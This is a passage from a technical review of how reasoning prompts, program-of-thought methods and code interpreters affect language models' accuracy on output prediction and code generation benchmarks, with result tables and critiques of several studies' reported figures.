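| Model | High reasoning, CoT prompt | High reasoning, no CoT prompt | Reasoning off or low, CoT prompt |
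|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55.4% | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57.0% | 41.7% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.4% | 60.6% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.2% | 57.4% | 54.8% |
| CWM | 51.8% | 42.0% | 36.5% |

With a chain-of-thought prompt, high reasoning added only 2.0 to 3.4 points for the first four models. CWM's 15.3-point difference is not comparable, because its "off" version was a pretrained model without the later stages of training. Liu and colleagues report an average advantage of 4.8 points across output and input prediction, but CWM accounts for more than half of it.

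The October study found much larger gains, of 33 to 55 points. The most likely explanation is that the models with reasoning off in RE2-Bench could still write out their steps in the response, while the October prompt left no room for them. If so, a prompted chain of thought can recover much of what built-in reasoning provides. However, the two studies also used different models and programs. Testing the models with both kinds of reasoning removed would settle the question, but Liu and colleagues did not do this.

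Without the chain-of-thought prompt, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 mini lost only 0.8 to 1.2 points, but DeepSeek lost 15.3 and CWM lost 9.8. DeepSeek and CWM both lost more on the simple problems than on the complex ones, though one would expect the reverse if they had lost the ability to follow long executions. The prompt's worked example also shows how to get from reasoning to a final answer, so some of the loss may be a formatting problem.

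Liu and colleagues report that the chain-of-thought prompt has an average benefit of 1.14 points for outputs and inputs together. They seem to have subtracted the average of the five altered settings from the average of all ten original ones. Comparing the same five models before and after the change gives 5.6 points for outputs and 1.5 for inputs.

Showing the answer's format mattered more. The original prompts gave the structure of the expected output, with the values left blank. Without this template, the same five models scored 8.9 points lower on output prediction overall and 15.4 points lower on the complex problems. Failures on realistic code can therefore come from writing an object in the wrong format, as well as from mistakes in tracing the program.

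In 129 of 5,000 comparisons, covering both output and input prediction, a model was right with reasoning off or low but wrong with high reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models were overthinking. Random variation could account for some of these cases, particularly for GPT-5 mini, whose random sampling cannot be turned off.

Reasoning errors are much like those seen in 2024. In one example, Gemini 3 Pro evaluated a condition that is true if a value is infinite or `nan`, Python's marker for an undefined number. The value was `nan`, but the model treated it as finite, skipped the rest of the condition and followed the wrong branch to the end.

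### Outputs that depend on several files

For RepoReasoner, Wang and colleagues took 858 test assertions from 14 Python projects and hid the expected value in each. The model's answer must exactly match one of the accepted answers. Wang and colleagues also made a version with new inputs and new expected values to reduce the chance that models had memorised the answers. The scores below are pass@1 when the model receives exactly the files that the test uses.

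| Model | Original tests | Rewritten tests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.1% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 66.6% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 62.4% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.7% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 51.9% | 45.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.8% | 42.0% |
| Qwen 14B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 46.8% | 43.8% |

Every model did worse on the rewritten tests, by 3.0 to 8.8 points. Memorised answers may explain some of the drop, though the rewritten tests were also meant to be more complex. DeepSeek-R1's score on the original tests fell further, to 58.5%, when a keyword search chose the files instead.

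Wang and colleagues did not compare prompts, so the effect of reasoning can only be inferred by comparing models. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, but it has 671 billion parameters, far more than some of the others. The two 14-billion-parameter Qwen models in the last rows are a closer match. On the original tests, the version trained to reason scored 4.0 points lower than the plain one, and Wang and colleagues conclude that training a small model to reason can do harm. But the same version scored 1.8 points higher on the rewritten tests, so the evidence for harm is weak.

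The reasoning version unusually often gave a variable name or another expression where the test required a value. This mistake made up 21.8% of its errors, compared with 5.2% for Qwen2.5-Coder. Plain Qwen2.5-14B had more trouble with format, which accounted for 35.3% of its errors. A typical case was writing `abc` without the quotation marks that make it a string. Across all the models, though, between half and 83% of the errors were well-formed answers with the wrong value.

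## Program of thought: the model writes code and an interpreter runs it

Program of thought is meant for questions stated in words, where no program exists yet. The model writes one and an interpreter runs it, whereas in output prediction the model has to work out what a given program outputs without running it.

### A compound-interest question

Maria deposits $1,500 in an account that pays 4% interest a year, compounded annually. How many dollars of interest has she earned after 6 years? The reference answer is 397.98.

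In the few-shot prompt, a short program that stores its result in `ans` follows each example question. For each dataset, Chen and colleagues generally wrote 10 to 20 such examples and kept the four to eight that worked best on a small validation set. Maria's question comes last, and the model continues with a program:

```python
deposit = 1500
annual_rate = 0.04
years = 6
balance = deposit
for _ in range(years):
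    balance = balance * (1 + annual_rate)
ans = balance - deposit
```

The interpreter runs the loop six times, and the balance grows from 1,500 to about 1,897.98. A script then reads `ans`, which is roughly 397.9785, rounds it to two decimals and compares it with the reference. They match, so the answer scores 1.

With a zero-shot prompt, the model sometimes wrote its reasoning in comments instead of code. Chen and colleagues therefore subtracted 2 from the logit of the `#` token, which multiplies the odds of choosing it by e⁻² ≈ 0.135.

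With a chain of thought, the model would have to get six multiplications with long decimals right, and more if the money stayed in the account longer. The interpreter can also use SymPy, a Python algebra library, to solve equations, such as finding the interest rate that turns one amount into another.

But the interpreter doesn't check whether the program solves the problem correctly. If the last line were `ans = balance`, the result would be 1,897.98, which is the account balance, not the interest. If the model used the simple-interest formula, `deposit * annual_rate * years`, the result would be 360. Both programs would run without an error, but their answers would score 0.

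Chen and colleagues examined 198 program-of-thought answers that had been marked wrong on numerical questions from TAT-QA, a set of questions about financial tables and text. The program used wrong values in 47% of them, had the wrong calculation steps in 33%, and had both faults in 15%. They judged the remaining 5% to be correct answers that the grader had rejected.

### Results on eight datasets

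The main experiments, from 2022, used Codex with few-shot prompts and greedy decoding. The scores are the share of correct answers:

| Dataset | Questions | Direct | CoT | PoT | Gain over CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school maths | 1,318 | 19.7% | 63.1% | 71.6% | +8.5 |
| AQuA, multiple-choice algebra | 253 | 29.5% | 45.3% | 54.1% | +8.8 |
| SVAMP, simple word problems | 1,000 | 69.9% | 76.4% | 85.2% | +8.8 |
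| TabMWP, problems with tables | 7,861 | 59.4% | 65.2% | 73.2% | +8.0 |
| FinQA, financial reports | 1,147 | 25.6% | 40.4% | 64.5% | +24.1 |
| ConvFinQA, finance in conversation | 421 | 40.0% | 45.6% | 64.6% | +19.0 |
| TAT-QA, financial tables and text | 1,668 | 55.0% | 61.4% | 69.0% | +7.6 |
| Average | | 42.7% | 56.7% | 68.9% | +12.2 |

The average gain of "around 12%" that Chen and colleagues report is therefore in percentage points. The eighth dataset, MultiArith, appears in the zero-shot test below.

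The matching rule differs between datasets. GSM8K, SVAMP and MultiArith use exact match after rounding. TabMWP, ConvFinQA and TAT-QA have official scoring scripts. For AQuA, the model receives the computed number and picks the closest option. On FinQA, Chen and colleagues helped chain of thought by accepting any answer within 0.1% of the reference, so small rounding differences don't explain the 24-point gain from program of thought. They attribute the gain to the model's arithmetic errors under chain of thought with large numbers, often in the millions.

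Keeping the chain of thought and correcting its arithmetic with a calculator is simpler, but it added only 2.3 points on GSM8K, 0.6 each on SVAMP and TabMWP, and nothing on AQuA. Chen and colleagues attribute the small gains to a rigid script that misses many calculations when applying the calculator.

Taking a majority vote over 40 Codex answers per question cut program of thought's lead over chain of thought from 8.5 points to 2.0 on GSM8K, where the arithmetic is easy, but only from 24.1 to 23.7 on FinQA. Voting works when the model's errors vary and the correct answer recurs, which is plausible for small numbers and much less so for large ones.

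Zero-shot program of thought averaged 66.1% on the five maths datasets, compared with 53.7% for chain of thought, but the choice of model could account for much of this gap. The chain-of-thought scores are for GPT-3 and come from Kojima and colleagues, while Chen and colleagues mainly used Codex. With few-shot chain of thought, Codex scored an average of 8.9 points higher than GPT-3 on four of the five datasets (GSM8K, AQuA, SVAMP and TabMWP).

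Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-4. Program of thought raised its score from 92.0% to 97.2% on GSM8K and from 58.2% to 74.0% on FinQA. On SVAMP, where the score was already 97.0%, it rose only to 97.4%.

### Is it the code or the interpreter?

PAL, which Gao and colleagues published in the same month, is nearly the same method. Its programs can include comments in ordinary language, though these brought no further benefit on maths questions. Gao and colleagues reused the example questions of earlier work where they could, so that a gain would not come from better examples, and they went beyond maths. With Codex, these were the shares of questions solved:

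| Task | Direct | CoT | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.7% | 65.6% | 72.0% |
| GSM-Hard | 5.0% | 23.1% | 61.2% |
| Coloured objects in a row | 75.7% | 86.3% | 95.1% |
| Facts about penguins in a table | 71.1% | 79.2% | 93.3% |
| Working out dates | 49.9% | 64.8% | 76.2% |
| Repeating words by instruction | 81.3% | 68.8% | 90.6% |
| Counting objects | 37.6% | 73.0% | 96.7% |

GSM-Hard is GSM8K with one number in each question replaced by a random integer of up to seven digits. This change lowered chain-of-thought accuracy by more than 40 points. Gao and colleagues compared the model's chain-of-thought reasoning on 25 pairs of original and modified questions and found it nearly identical in 16, so the errors were mostly in arithmetic. PAL's accuracy also fell, by 10.8 points. Its interpreter does the arithmetic, so the unusual numbers must have caused other errors, perhaps by making the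 questions harder to understand.

To test whether the gain in accuracy came from the code or the interpreter, Gao and colleagues had Codex write the program and then work out the answer without running it. Its score on GSM8K fell from 72.0% to 23.2%, far below chain of thought and close to direct prompting. This fits the theory that models do better when they write out intermediate values, since the program lists only the operations.

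In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison by letting the model reason through the program. They gave six models 1,113 problems from 40 kinds of algorithmic task, such as sorting, graph search and long arithmetic, and ran each problem three times. Accuracy was 17.21% when the models reasoned in language and 17.37% when they wrote a program and simulated it in text. When Python ran those programs, accuracy was 48.84%. In 33.08% of all cases, running the program gave the right answer and simulating it did not, while the reverse happened in 1.61%.

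On these tasks, writing code didn't help unless an interpreter ran it. The result may not carry over to the strongest reasoning models, since the six tested included older ones such as GPT-4o mini and Mixtral. GPT-5.6 Sol, which predicted most outputs correctly with high reasoning, would presumably lose much less accuracy by simulating the code instead of running it. Even with Python, the models in the study failed on half the problems, because an interpreter can't correct a wrong program.

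Program of thought is more accurate when the model writes readable code, even though the interpreter doesn't need it. When Chen and colleagues replaced the variable names with `a`, `b` and `c`, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.6% to 60.2%. Writing one equation instead of several small steps lowered it to 45.8%. Gao and colleagues found a similar drop with meaningless names, and recovered most of it by adding comments that explained them.

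PAL also depends on a model's coding skill. On GSM8K, it was less accurate than chain of thought with the early text-davinci-001 but more accurate with the two later versions.

### Mixing Python with the model's own judgement

Some steps are easy to name in a program but nearly impossible to code:

```python
objects = {"orange": 1, "violin": 1, "peach": 2}
fruits = 0
for name in objects:
    if is_fruit(name):
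        fruits += objects[name]
```

Python has no function `is_fruit`, so ordinary program of thought would crash here. *Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023) has the interpreter run every line it can and passes the others to the language model. The model returns "true" for the orange and the peach and "false" for the violin, and Python adds the numbers to get 3. The interpreter and the model share the same record of variables, so execution can switch between them inside a loop.

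Li and colleagues tested this with text-davinci-003 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks that range from multi-step arithmetic to recommending films. Each prompt included three examples from the same task.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct | 55% |
| Chain of thought | 72% |
| Program, Python only | 48% |
| Program, model states the answer | 57% |
| Program, model writes a trace | 63% |
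| Program, Python first, model if the whole program fails | 80% |
| Program, Python and model line by line | 84% |

The Python-only score is low because many of the tasks cannot be fully written as code, and every crash counts as a wrong answer. Chain of Code did particularly well on the algorithmic tasks and about as well as chain of thought on the language tasks. Writing a trace scored 6 points higher than stating the answer at once, another small result in favour of scratchpads.

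The advantage over chain of thought was smaller when the examples came from other tasks. It was 6 points for text-davinci-003 (61% against 55%) and zero for a version of PaLM 2 trained on code (47% each). Much of the advantage seems to come from examples that show how to program the task being tested.

### When writing code lowers accuracy

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Program-of-Thought Works for Reasoning?*, suspected that the complexity of the code matters. They score a program by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One reflects the size, variety and depth of its syntax tree. The other rises with D × V, where

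D = (n₁ / 2) · (N₂ / n₂) and V = E − N + 2

Here n₁ is the number of distinct operators, N₂ is the total number of operands, and n₂ is the number of distinct operands. V is the cyclomatic complexity, computed from the number of edges (E) and nodes (N) in the program's control-flow graph. It is 1 for code that runs straight through and increases by 1 with each simple loop or condition, so Maria's program has V = 2.

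Bi and colleagues had ChatGPT generate about 60,000 maths problems with code solutions, and sorted them into low-, medium- and high-complexity groups. They then fine-tuned LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion parameters on 1,700 examples from each group. Training on the medium-complexity group gave the best accuracy on four maths datasets, though the differences nearly vanished in the largest model.

Despite the paper's title, this is evidence about training data, not prompts. The three groups also contain different problems, and simple code tends to go with simple questions. The models trained on the low-complexity group may have done worse because they learned less from its problems, regardless of code style.

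The more practical problem is deciding when to use code at all. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, chose 14 tasks that a program can solve in principle, and told models to answer either only in text or only in code. GPT-4o's success rates on six of them show how far apart the results can be:

| Task | Text only | Code only |
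|---|---|---|
| Multiplying numbers | 38% | 100% |
| Path planning | 44% | 71% |
| GSM-Hard | 80% | 82% |
| Working out dates | 88% | 64% |
| BoxLift, a planning task | 57% | 30% |
| Game of 24 | 23% | 5% |

Text reasoning did better than code on 9 of the 14 tasks. On GSM-Hard, GPT-4o gained only 2 points from code, whereas PAL had led chain of thought by 38 points with Codex. The set-ups differ, but GPT-4o seems to have made far fewer mistakes than Codex in this sort of arithmetic.

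Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues found several reasons for the losses. A planning task needs a long program that checks constraints and simulates moves, and one of the published BoxLift programs never stops. On date questions, the code format seems to restrict the model's reasoning.

A subtler failure occurs in the Game of 24, where the player must combine numbers such as 1, 4, 6 and 12 into an expression that equals 24. A useful program tries all the combinations and finds (12 − 6) × 4 × 1. But a model told to use code often wrote a program that tested a single guess, so it was still reasoning in text, only in Python syntax. GPT-4o solved 5% of these puzzles when told to use code, and 88% when the question came with the standard prompt of AutoGen, a framework for building AI agents.

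Letting the model choose between text and code isn't reliable. With OpenAI's Code Interpreter, GPT-4o multiplied small numbers correctly in text and large ones correctly in code, but it got some in between wrong because it kept answering in text when it should have used code. The weaker GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini switched to code at smaller numbers and got all of them right.

In the method with the highest average score, the model answered once in text and once in code, then combined the two answers. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues scored each method by dividing its success rate on each task by the best rate for that task, then averaging the results. Across the six models, the combination scored 79.5, code alone 77.2 and text alone 73.9. The combination used more tokens and took longer, and it did not help every model.

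### Reasoning models with an interpreter

The same experiment also tested OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, on five of the hardest tasks. Telling it to use only code raised its average success rate from 63.6% to 73.8%, but lowered GPT-4o's average on those tasks from 41.2% to 36.6%. o1-preview gained the most on BoxLift, where it rose from 56% to 86% while GPT-4o fell by 27 points. o1-preview probably improved because it could plan a correct program before writing it. Reasoning models may still need the interpreter, and may use it better than non-reasoning models do.

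Program of thought originally meant writing one program and running it once. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) traces the development from this method to models that learn through reinforcement learning to call an interpreter while they reason. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes how such a system works. At each turn the model writes either text or code. A sandbox runs any code, returns the output or an error message, and keeps the variables for the next turn. The model can use the error message to repair a program that crashes, but it gets no error message if the program computes Maria's balance instead of her interest, so it has to notice that mistake itself.

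One system prompt in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) allows the model to execute code up to 20 times during its reasoning and instructs it to prefer code execution to reasoning in language whenever possible.

To measure how much an interpreter adds to a model's accuracy, researchers must also test the same model without it. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, two models with access to Python, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.7, both solved 99.2% of the problems from AIME 2025, a maths competition. On the harder IMOAnswerBench, GPT-OSS solved 77.3% and MiniMax 76.3%. GPT-OSS called Python on 99.7% of problems and MiniMax on 66.4%, so more frequent use brought no clear advantage.

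Training a reasoning model to use the interpreter doesn't guarantee a large gain. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) notes that one such method, ReTool, brought only limited improvement to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) found that many tool-trained models still derive a large share of their final answers in text, which can reintroduce arithmetic errors. The paper's model, THINC, writes no text between its code blocks, so its answer must come from the interpreter.

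### Predicting the expected output of a test

Program of thought applies directly to predicting the outputs of software tests. A test pairs an input with the output a correct program should return, and someone has to work out that output before a correct program exists. In LiveCodeBench's version of the task, the model must state the output from a contest problem's description and an input. Unlike in CRUXEval, it gets no program to follow.

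*DuET* combines the two methods it compares, running code and simulating pseudocode. The model writes ten pseudocode outlines for each method. It translates one set into Python for the interpreter to run and works through the other in text. The final answer is the most common output, with a method's outputs counting double if all its valid outputs agree.

The methods scored as follows with GPT-4 Turbo on 442 problems. They all choose an output by voting, and pass@1 here is the share of problems where that output was correct.

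| Method | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| State the output directly | 74.2% |
| Run the generated code | 75.5% |
| Simulate the generated code | 72.2% |
| Simulate pseudocode | 74.1% |
| Simulate both code and pseudocode | 73.6% |
| Run the code and also simulate it | 77.4% |
| Run the code and simulate pseudocode | 80.8% |

Neither path alone was much better than a direct answer, but combining them gained more than 5 points. Doubling a path's votes when they all agreed added another 0.3 points. The gain probably did not come from having more votes, because pooling two kinds of simulation did not help at all.

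Combining the two methods works because they fail on different problems. *DuET* splits a subset of 76 problems by whether GPT-4 Turbo's code passed all the tests. When it did, running the code gave the right answer every time, and simulating pseudocode did so 86.7% of the time. When the code failed at least one test, running it was right 39.4% of the time and simulating pseudocode 53.9%. The combined method reached 97.3% and 51.1%, close to the better method in each group, without information about which group a problem belonged to.

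One of the published cases asks how many digits must be deleted from 2245047 to make it divisible by 25. The answer is 2, because deleting the last two digits leaves 22450. In the simulation, the model counted two zeros in the number instead of one and concluded that no deletion was necessary, a mistake the generated program did not make.

In another case the program was at fault. The task was to produce the smallest possible list by swapping certain numbers. The program sorted the numbers but not the positions it put them back into, so a small number could end up too far back. The pseudocode only specified replacing the old values with the sorted ones, and the model did this correctly when it worked through the steps in text. This is also why it helps to simulate pseudocode instead of the finished program, since a faithful simulation would repeat the program's errors.

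The gain extended beyond GPT-4 Turbo. On the 76 problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 34.0% with direct answers, 46.3% by running code and 53.3% with both paths. For Mistral Large, each path alone scored lower than direct answers (55.7% and 46.3% against 59.2%), but both together scored 67.1%. This may be partly because *DuET* falls back on a direct prediction, a third source of answers, when the simulations disagree. With so few problems, each score has a standard error of 5 to 6 points.

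Predicted outputs can then serve as tests for choosing among candidate programs. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 20 programs for each of 554 easy contest problems, and a program picked without any tests was right 33.9% of the time. Tests with directly predicted outputs raised this to 54.2%. Tests whose outputs came only from running generated code raised it to 48.6%, and using both kinds of test raised it to 57.4%. If most of a model's programs share a mistake, the expected outputs computed from them will be wrong in the same way, and the faulty programs will pass.

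## Benchmark comparisons of reasoning prompts for writing code

Studies that compare reasoning prompts for writing code nearly always report pass@1, not exact match. The percentages below are pass@1 unless otherwise noted.

### Structured chain of thought and self-planning

Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting did little for code at first. In 2023, ChatGPT solved 52.5% of HumanEval when the prompt contained three example problems with their code, and 53.3% when the examples also included a chain of thought. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Structured Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Code Generation*, attributed the small gain to writing the chain in ordinary language, which can leave it unclear which steps belong inside a loop. They introduced the structured chain of thought, a plan that follows program structures and states the types of the program's inputs and outputs.

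Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2023) offer a different explanation in *Self-planning Code Generation with Large Language Models*. They argue that a detailed chain of thought is about as hard to get right as the code because it describes the same solution. Their method, self-planning, instead prompts the model for a short numbered list of subtasks. For example, "Check if a number is prime" is a single step, with no description of how to check.

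One HumanEval problem asks for the n-th number that is both a Fibonacci number and a prime. A plan in this style might read:

1. Generate the Fibonacci numbers in order.
2. Check whether each number is prime.
3. Count the primes found so far.
4. Return the current number when the count reaches n.

The plan then goes back to the model together with the problem, and the model writes the code:

```python
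def is_prime(m):
    return m > 1 and all(m % d for d in range(2, int(m ** 0.5) + 1))

def prime_fib(n):
    a, b, found = 0, 1, 0
    while True:
        a, b = b, a + b
        if is_prime(a):
            found += 1
            if found == n:
                return a
```

A structured chain of thought for this function would show more of the control flow, with a loop that moves to the next Fibonacci number and a branch inside it that raises the count if the number is prime. Without a plan, the version of Codex that Jiang and colleagues used listed the problem's five example answers, then computed Fibonacci numbers without checking whether they were prime.

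The two methods had almost the same effect on HumanEval:

| Prompt | ChatGPT (Li and colleagues) | Codex (Jiang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, no examples | 49.7% | 48.1% |
| Direct, with examples | 52.5% | 52.6% |
| Chain of thought | 53.3% | 53.9% |
| Structured chain of thought | 60.6% | – |
| Self-planning | – | 60.3% |
| Plan derived from the reference code | – | 74.4% |

Both papers report relative gains. Li and colleagues report a gain of up to 13.79% over chain-of-thought prompting, which is 7.4 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues report a gain of up to 25.4% over direct prompting without examples, which is 12.2 points, but their gain over direct prompting with examples is only 7.7 points.

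Structure may not explain all of the gain Li and colleagues reported, because their second prompt also included an instruction to double-check the plan and fix any mistakes. In Jiang and colleagues' study, self-planning's lead over direct prompting with examples fell from 7.7 points to 2.0 (46.2% against 44.2%) on HumanEval-ET, which adds more than 100 tests to each problem. Its lead over direct prompting without examples shrank to 1.3 points (76.3% against 75.0%) when the model had ten attempts at each original problem.

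Plans helped most on difficult problems. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the difficulty of each problem and then reviewed the ratings by hand. Self-planning raised Codex's score from 65.2% to 71.2% on the easiest group and from 31.1% to 50.2% on the hardest.

Results also depended on which model wrote the plan. The score of a smaller, 13-billion-parameter version of Codex fell from 34.0% to 30.1% when it followed its own plans but rose to 44.9% with plans from the larger version, so the small model could evidently use a good plan but not write one.

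Jiang and colleagues also tried the instruction "Let's think step by step". Codex solved only 18.0% of the problems when it had to write its reasoning and the code in one response. When a second prompt asked for the code separately, it solved 50.6%, slightly more than with a direct prompt. Most of the apparent harm therefore came from asking for both in one response.

### Competition problems and repeated attempts

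HumanEval problems are short, and many need no plan. In *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?*, Zheng, Decugis and colleagues (2024) used programming contest problems, where the wrong algorithm can make a program too slow to pass. They combined eight reasoning prompts, which come before the code, with six instruction prompts, which shape the code itself. A reasoning prompt might ask the model to explain the example inputs and outputs, and an instruction prompt might ask for helper functions or a simple first solution.

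They also let the model try again after a failure. Their best method for the newer models uses no reasoning prompt on the first attempt. If the program fails the public tests, the model receives the test results and a reasoning prompt before its next attempt.

The first two rows below give pass@1 on the 165 test problems of CodeContests. The other rows allow three programs per problem but only one submission, chosen using the public tests.

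| Method | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, direct | 17.0% | 23.2% | 27.8% |
| One attempt, chain of thought | 25.5% | 25.5% | 25.1% |
| Three separate attempts, direct | 27.6% | 27.3% | 32.9% |
| Three separate attempts, chain of thought | 29.0% | 28.9% | 31.8% |
| Up to three attempts with test results | 23.1% | 29.5% | 35.4% |
| The same, with chain of thought | 31.5% | 31.5% | 40.1% |

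With a single attempt, chain of thought raised GPT-4o's score by 8.5 points and lowered the largest Llama's by 2.7, a drop of four or five problems. GPT-4o's gain nearly disappeared when it had three separate attempts with each prompt. GPT-4o scored lower when given only test results as feedback than with three fresh attempts, perhaps because a model that sees its failed program tends to patch it even when it needs a new idea. Zheng and colleagues found that more detailed feedback made successive programs more alike.

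One reasoning step before the code gave the largest improvement. Adding a second or third step didn't increase the improvement and sometimes reduced it. Some plans made the results worse because they proposed a brute-force method that exceeded the time limit.

For Llama 3.1 70B, the best combination of prompts raised pass@100 from 48.9% to 54.1% but lowered pass@1 from 16.7% to 16.1%. The worst combination lowered them to 43.5% and 13.2%. Zheng and colleagues chose the best combination by its pass@100 on the same test problems, so that gain is probably too high. Their second benchmark, TACO, is a better check because they had already chosen the retry method they tested on it. With three programs generated and one submitted per problem, Llama 3.1 70B rose from 31.6% to 32.3% on the easy problems and from 1.8% to 2.6% on the hardest.

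### Five prompting methods on six models

These early results did not show whether plans would help with newer models, other languages or longer tasks. In December 2025, Jin, Li and colleagues published the broadest comparison, *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*. The paper's information-theoretic argument is flawed, but its experiments do not depend on that argument.

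They tested five ways to obtain a program:

- **Direct:** the model writes the code from the problem description.
- **Step by step:** the same prompt ends with "Let's think step by step".
- **Self-planning:** GPT-5-Mini writes a plan, and the tested model writes the code from it.
- **Structured chain of thought:** GPT-5-Mini writes the plan in a fixed template with sequences, branches and loops.
- **DeepSeek-R1 chain:** DeepSeek-R1 writes a long chain of thought, including alternative solutions and self-corrections, and the tested model writes the code from it.

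The six Python benchmarks were MBPP, HumanEval, OpenEval, CodeHarmony, MHPP and BigCodeBench. MHPP contains 210 handwritten problems that are meant to be harder than those in MBPP and HumanEval, and BigCodeBench asks for longer programs that call many library functions. The table gives each model's average over the six:

| Model | Direct | Step by step | Self-planning | Structured | DeepSeek-R1 chain |
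|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 43.6% | 44.7% | 49.8% | 49.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.7% | 46.5% | 55.2% | 55.1% | 58.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 56.8% | 55.1% | 58.5% | 56.2% | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 56.9% | 52.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 60.0% | 54.3% | 61.6% | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| GPT-5 | 59.8% | 59.1% | 61.1% | 60.1% | 61.3% |
| Average | 53.8% | 52.0% | 57.7% | 56.6% | 58.5% |

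These averages come from the individual benchmark scores. The paper's table swaps the direct and step-by-step averages for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and GPT-3.5. Telling those two models to think step by step therefore helped them by 1.1 and 0.7 points, although Jin and colleagues conclude that it underperforms throughout.

Supplied plans and reasoning chains raised the overall average by 2.8 to 4.7 points. The abstract reports an average improvement of 5–12% for structured methods, but only the two weakest models gained that many percentage points. GPT-5 gained 1.2 points from self-planning and 0.2 from the structured template. The structured plans slightly lowered Qwen2.5-Coder 32B's score.

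#### Easy and hard problems

Most of the benefit from plans came from one benchmark, MHPP, where self-planning raised the six-model average from 39.0% to 56.9%. On the other five benchmarks, self-planning added only about 1 point and the structured template added 0.1.

| Model and benchmark | Direct | Step by step | Self-planning | Structured | DeepSeek-R1 chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MBPP | 52.8% | 51.0% | 53.8% | 54.6% | 59.8% |
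| GPT-5, MBPP | 58.0% | 55.6% | 55.8% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| GPT-3.5, MHPP | 23.8% | 25.7% | 52.4% | 51.0% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5, MHPP | 57.1% | 61.4% | 68.1% | 65.7% | 64.8% |

Jin and colleagues attribute the contrast to difficulty, since a simple function needs no plan. But MBPP can't be easy in the usual sense if GPT-5 fails 42% of its problems. Every model scores between 50% and 63% on MBPP with every prompt, which suggests that something other than programming skill limits the scores. Jiang and colleagues suspected that some MBPP descriptions leave out information needed to solve the problem, which a plan written from the same description can't supply.

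On BigCodeBench, self-planning barely changed the average, while the structured template lowered it from 26.1% to 22.5%. A template of sequences, branches and loops may be a poor guide to a task that depends on calling the right library functions. With DeepSeek-R1's chains, only GPT-3.5 and the 7B model gained the 8–13% that Jin and colleagues report as consistent. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B gained nothing, and Qwen3-Coder 30B lost 1.4 points.

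#### The fall after "Let's think step by step"

The average loss of 1.8 points from thinking step by step depends heavily on the two Qwen3 models' results on BigCodeBench, where both fell from 31.76% to 14.19%. These percentages correspond to 47 and 21 tasks out of 148, although the paper describes the benchmark as having about 1,140. The two models also have the same step-by-step score on HumanEval, 85.98%.

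Jin and colleagues suggest that the Qwen3 models reason poorly because only a fraction of their parameters is active for each token. That would not explain why two models of different sizes fell to exactly the same scores. It also conflicts with the paper's multilingual test, in which the same instruction raised the two models' averages by 1.4 and 2.2 points. The fall could have come from a script that failed to find the code in longer responses, or from an error in recording the results. Without the two BigCodeBench results, the average loss is 0.9 points.

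#### Who solved the problem?

In Jin and colleagues' planning conditions, another model had already worked on the problem, though they describe their main result as a benefit of external guidance. With DeepSeek-R1's chains, GPT-3.5's score on HumanEval rose from 68.3% to 95.7%, the same as GPT-5's score with a direct prompt. GPT-3.5 may have only had to turn DeepSeek-R1's solution into a clean program, so the gain doesn't show that it learned to reason.

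An experiment from October 2026 supports this reading. In *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, Huang, Pang and colleagues switched off Qwen3-32B's own reasoning and gave it complete reasoning chains from other models. Its accuracy was close to that of the model that wrote the chains, even when Qwen3 did better by itself. On HumanEval Pro, a harder version of HumanEval, QwQ-32B had solved 79.3% of the problems. Qwen3 also solved 79.3% with QwQ's chains, compared with about 71% by itself. On MBPP Pro, the chains came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had solved 65.8%. Qwen3 solved 66.0% with those chains and 68.1% by itself.

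Jin and colleagues found similar evidence in their own test of plan quality, which compared GPT-5-Mini's structured plans with plans from a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model that used the same template. Across 12 programming languages, the six models averaged about 71% with direct prompts, 77% with GPT-5-Mini's plans and 69% with the small model's plans. Every model except GPT-3.5 did worse with the small model's plans than with none. GPT-5-Mini's plans were also longer, averaging 380 tokens to the small model's 150, so the test doesn't separate the effect of correctness from that of detail.

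However, access to a stronger model's solution can't explain every gain, because GPT-5-Mini's plans raised the larger GPT-5's score on MHPP by 11 points. A plan may help there by restating a long description or by adding a second attempt at the problem. To separate these effects, the researchers would have to report how often GPT-5-Mini solves each benchmark's problems alone and have each model write its own plans.

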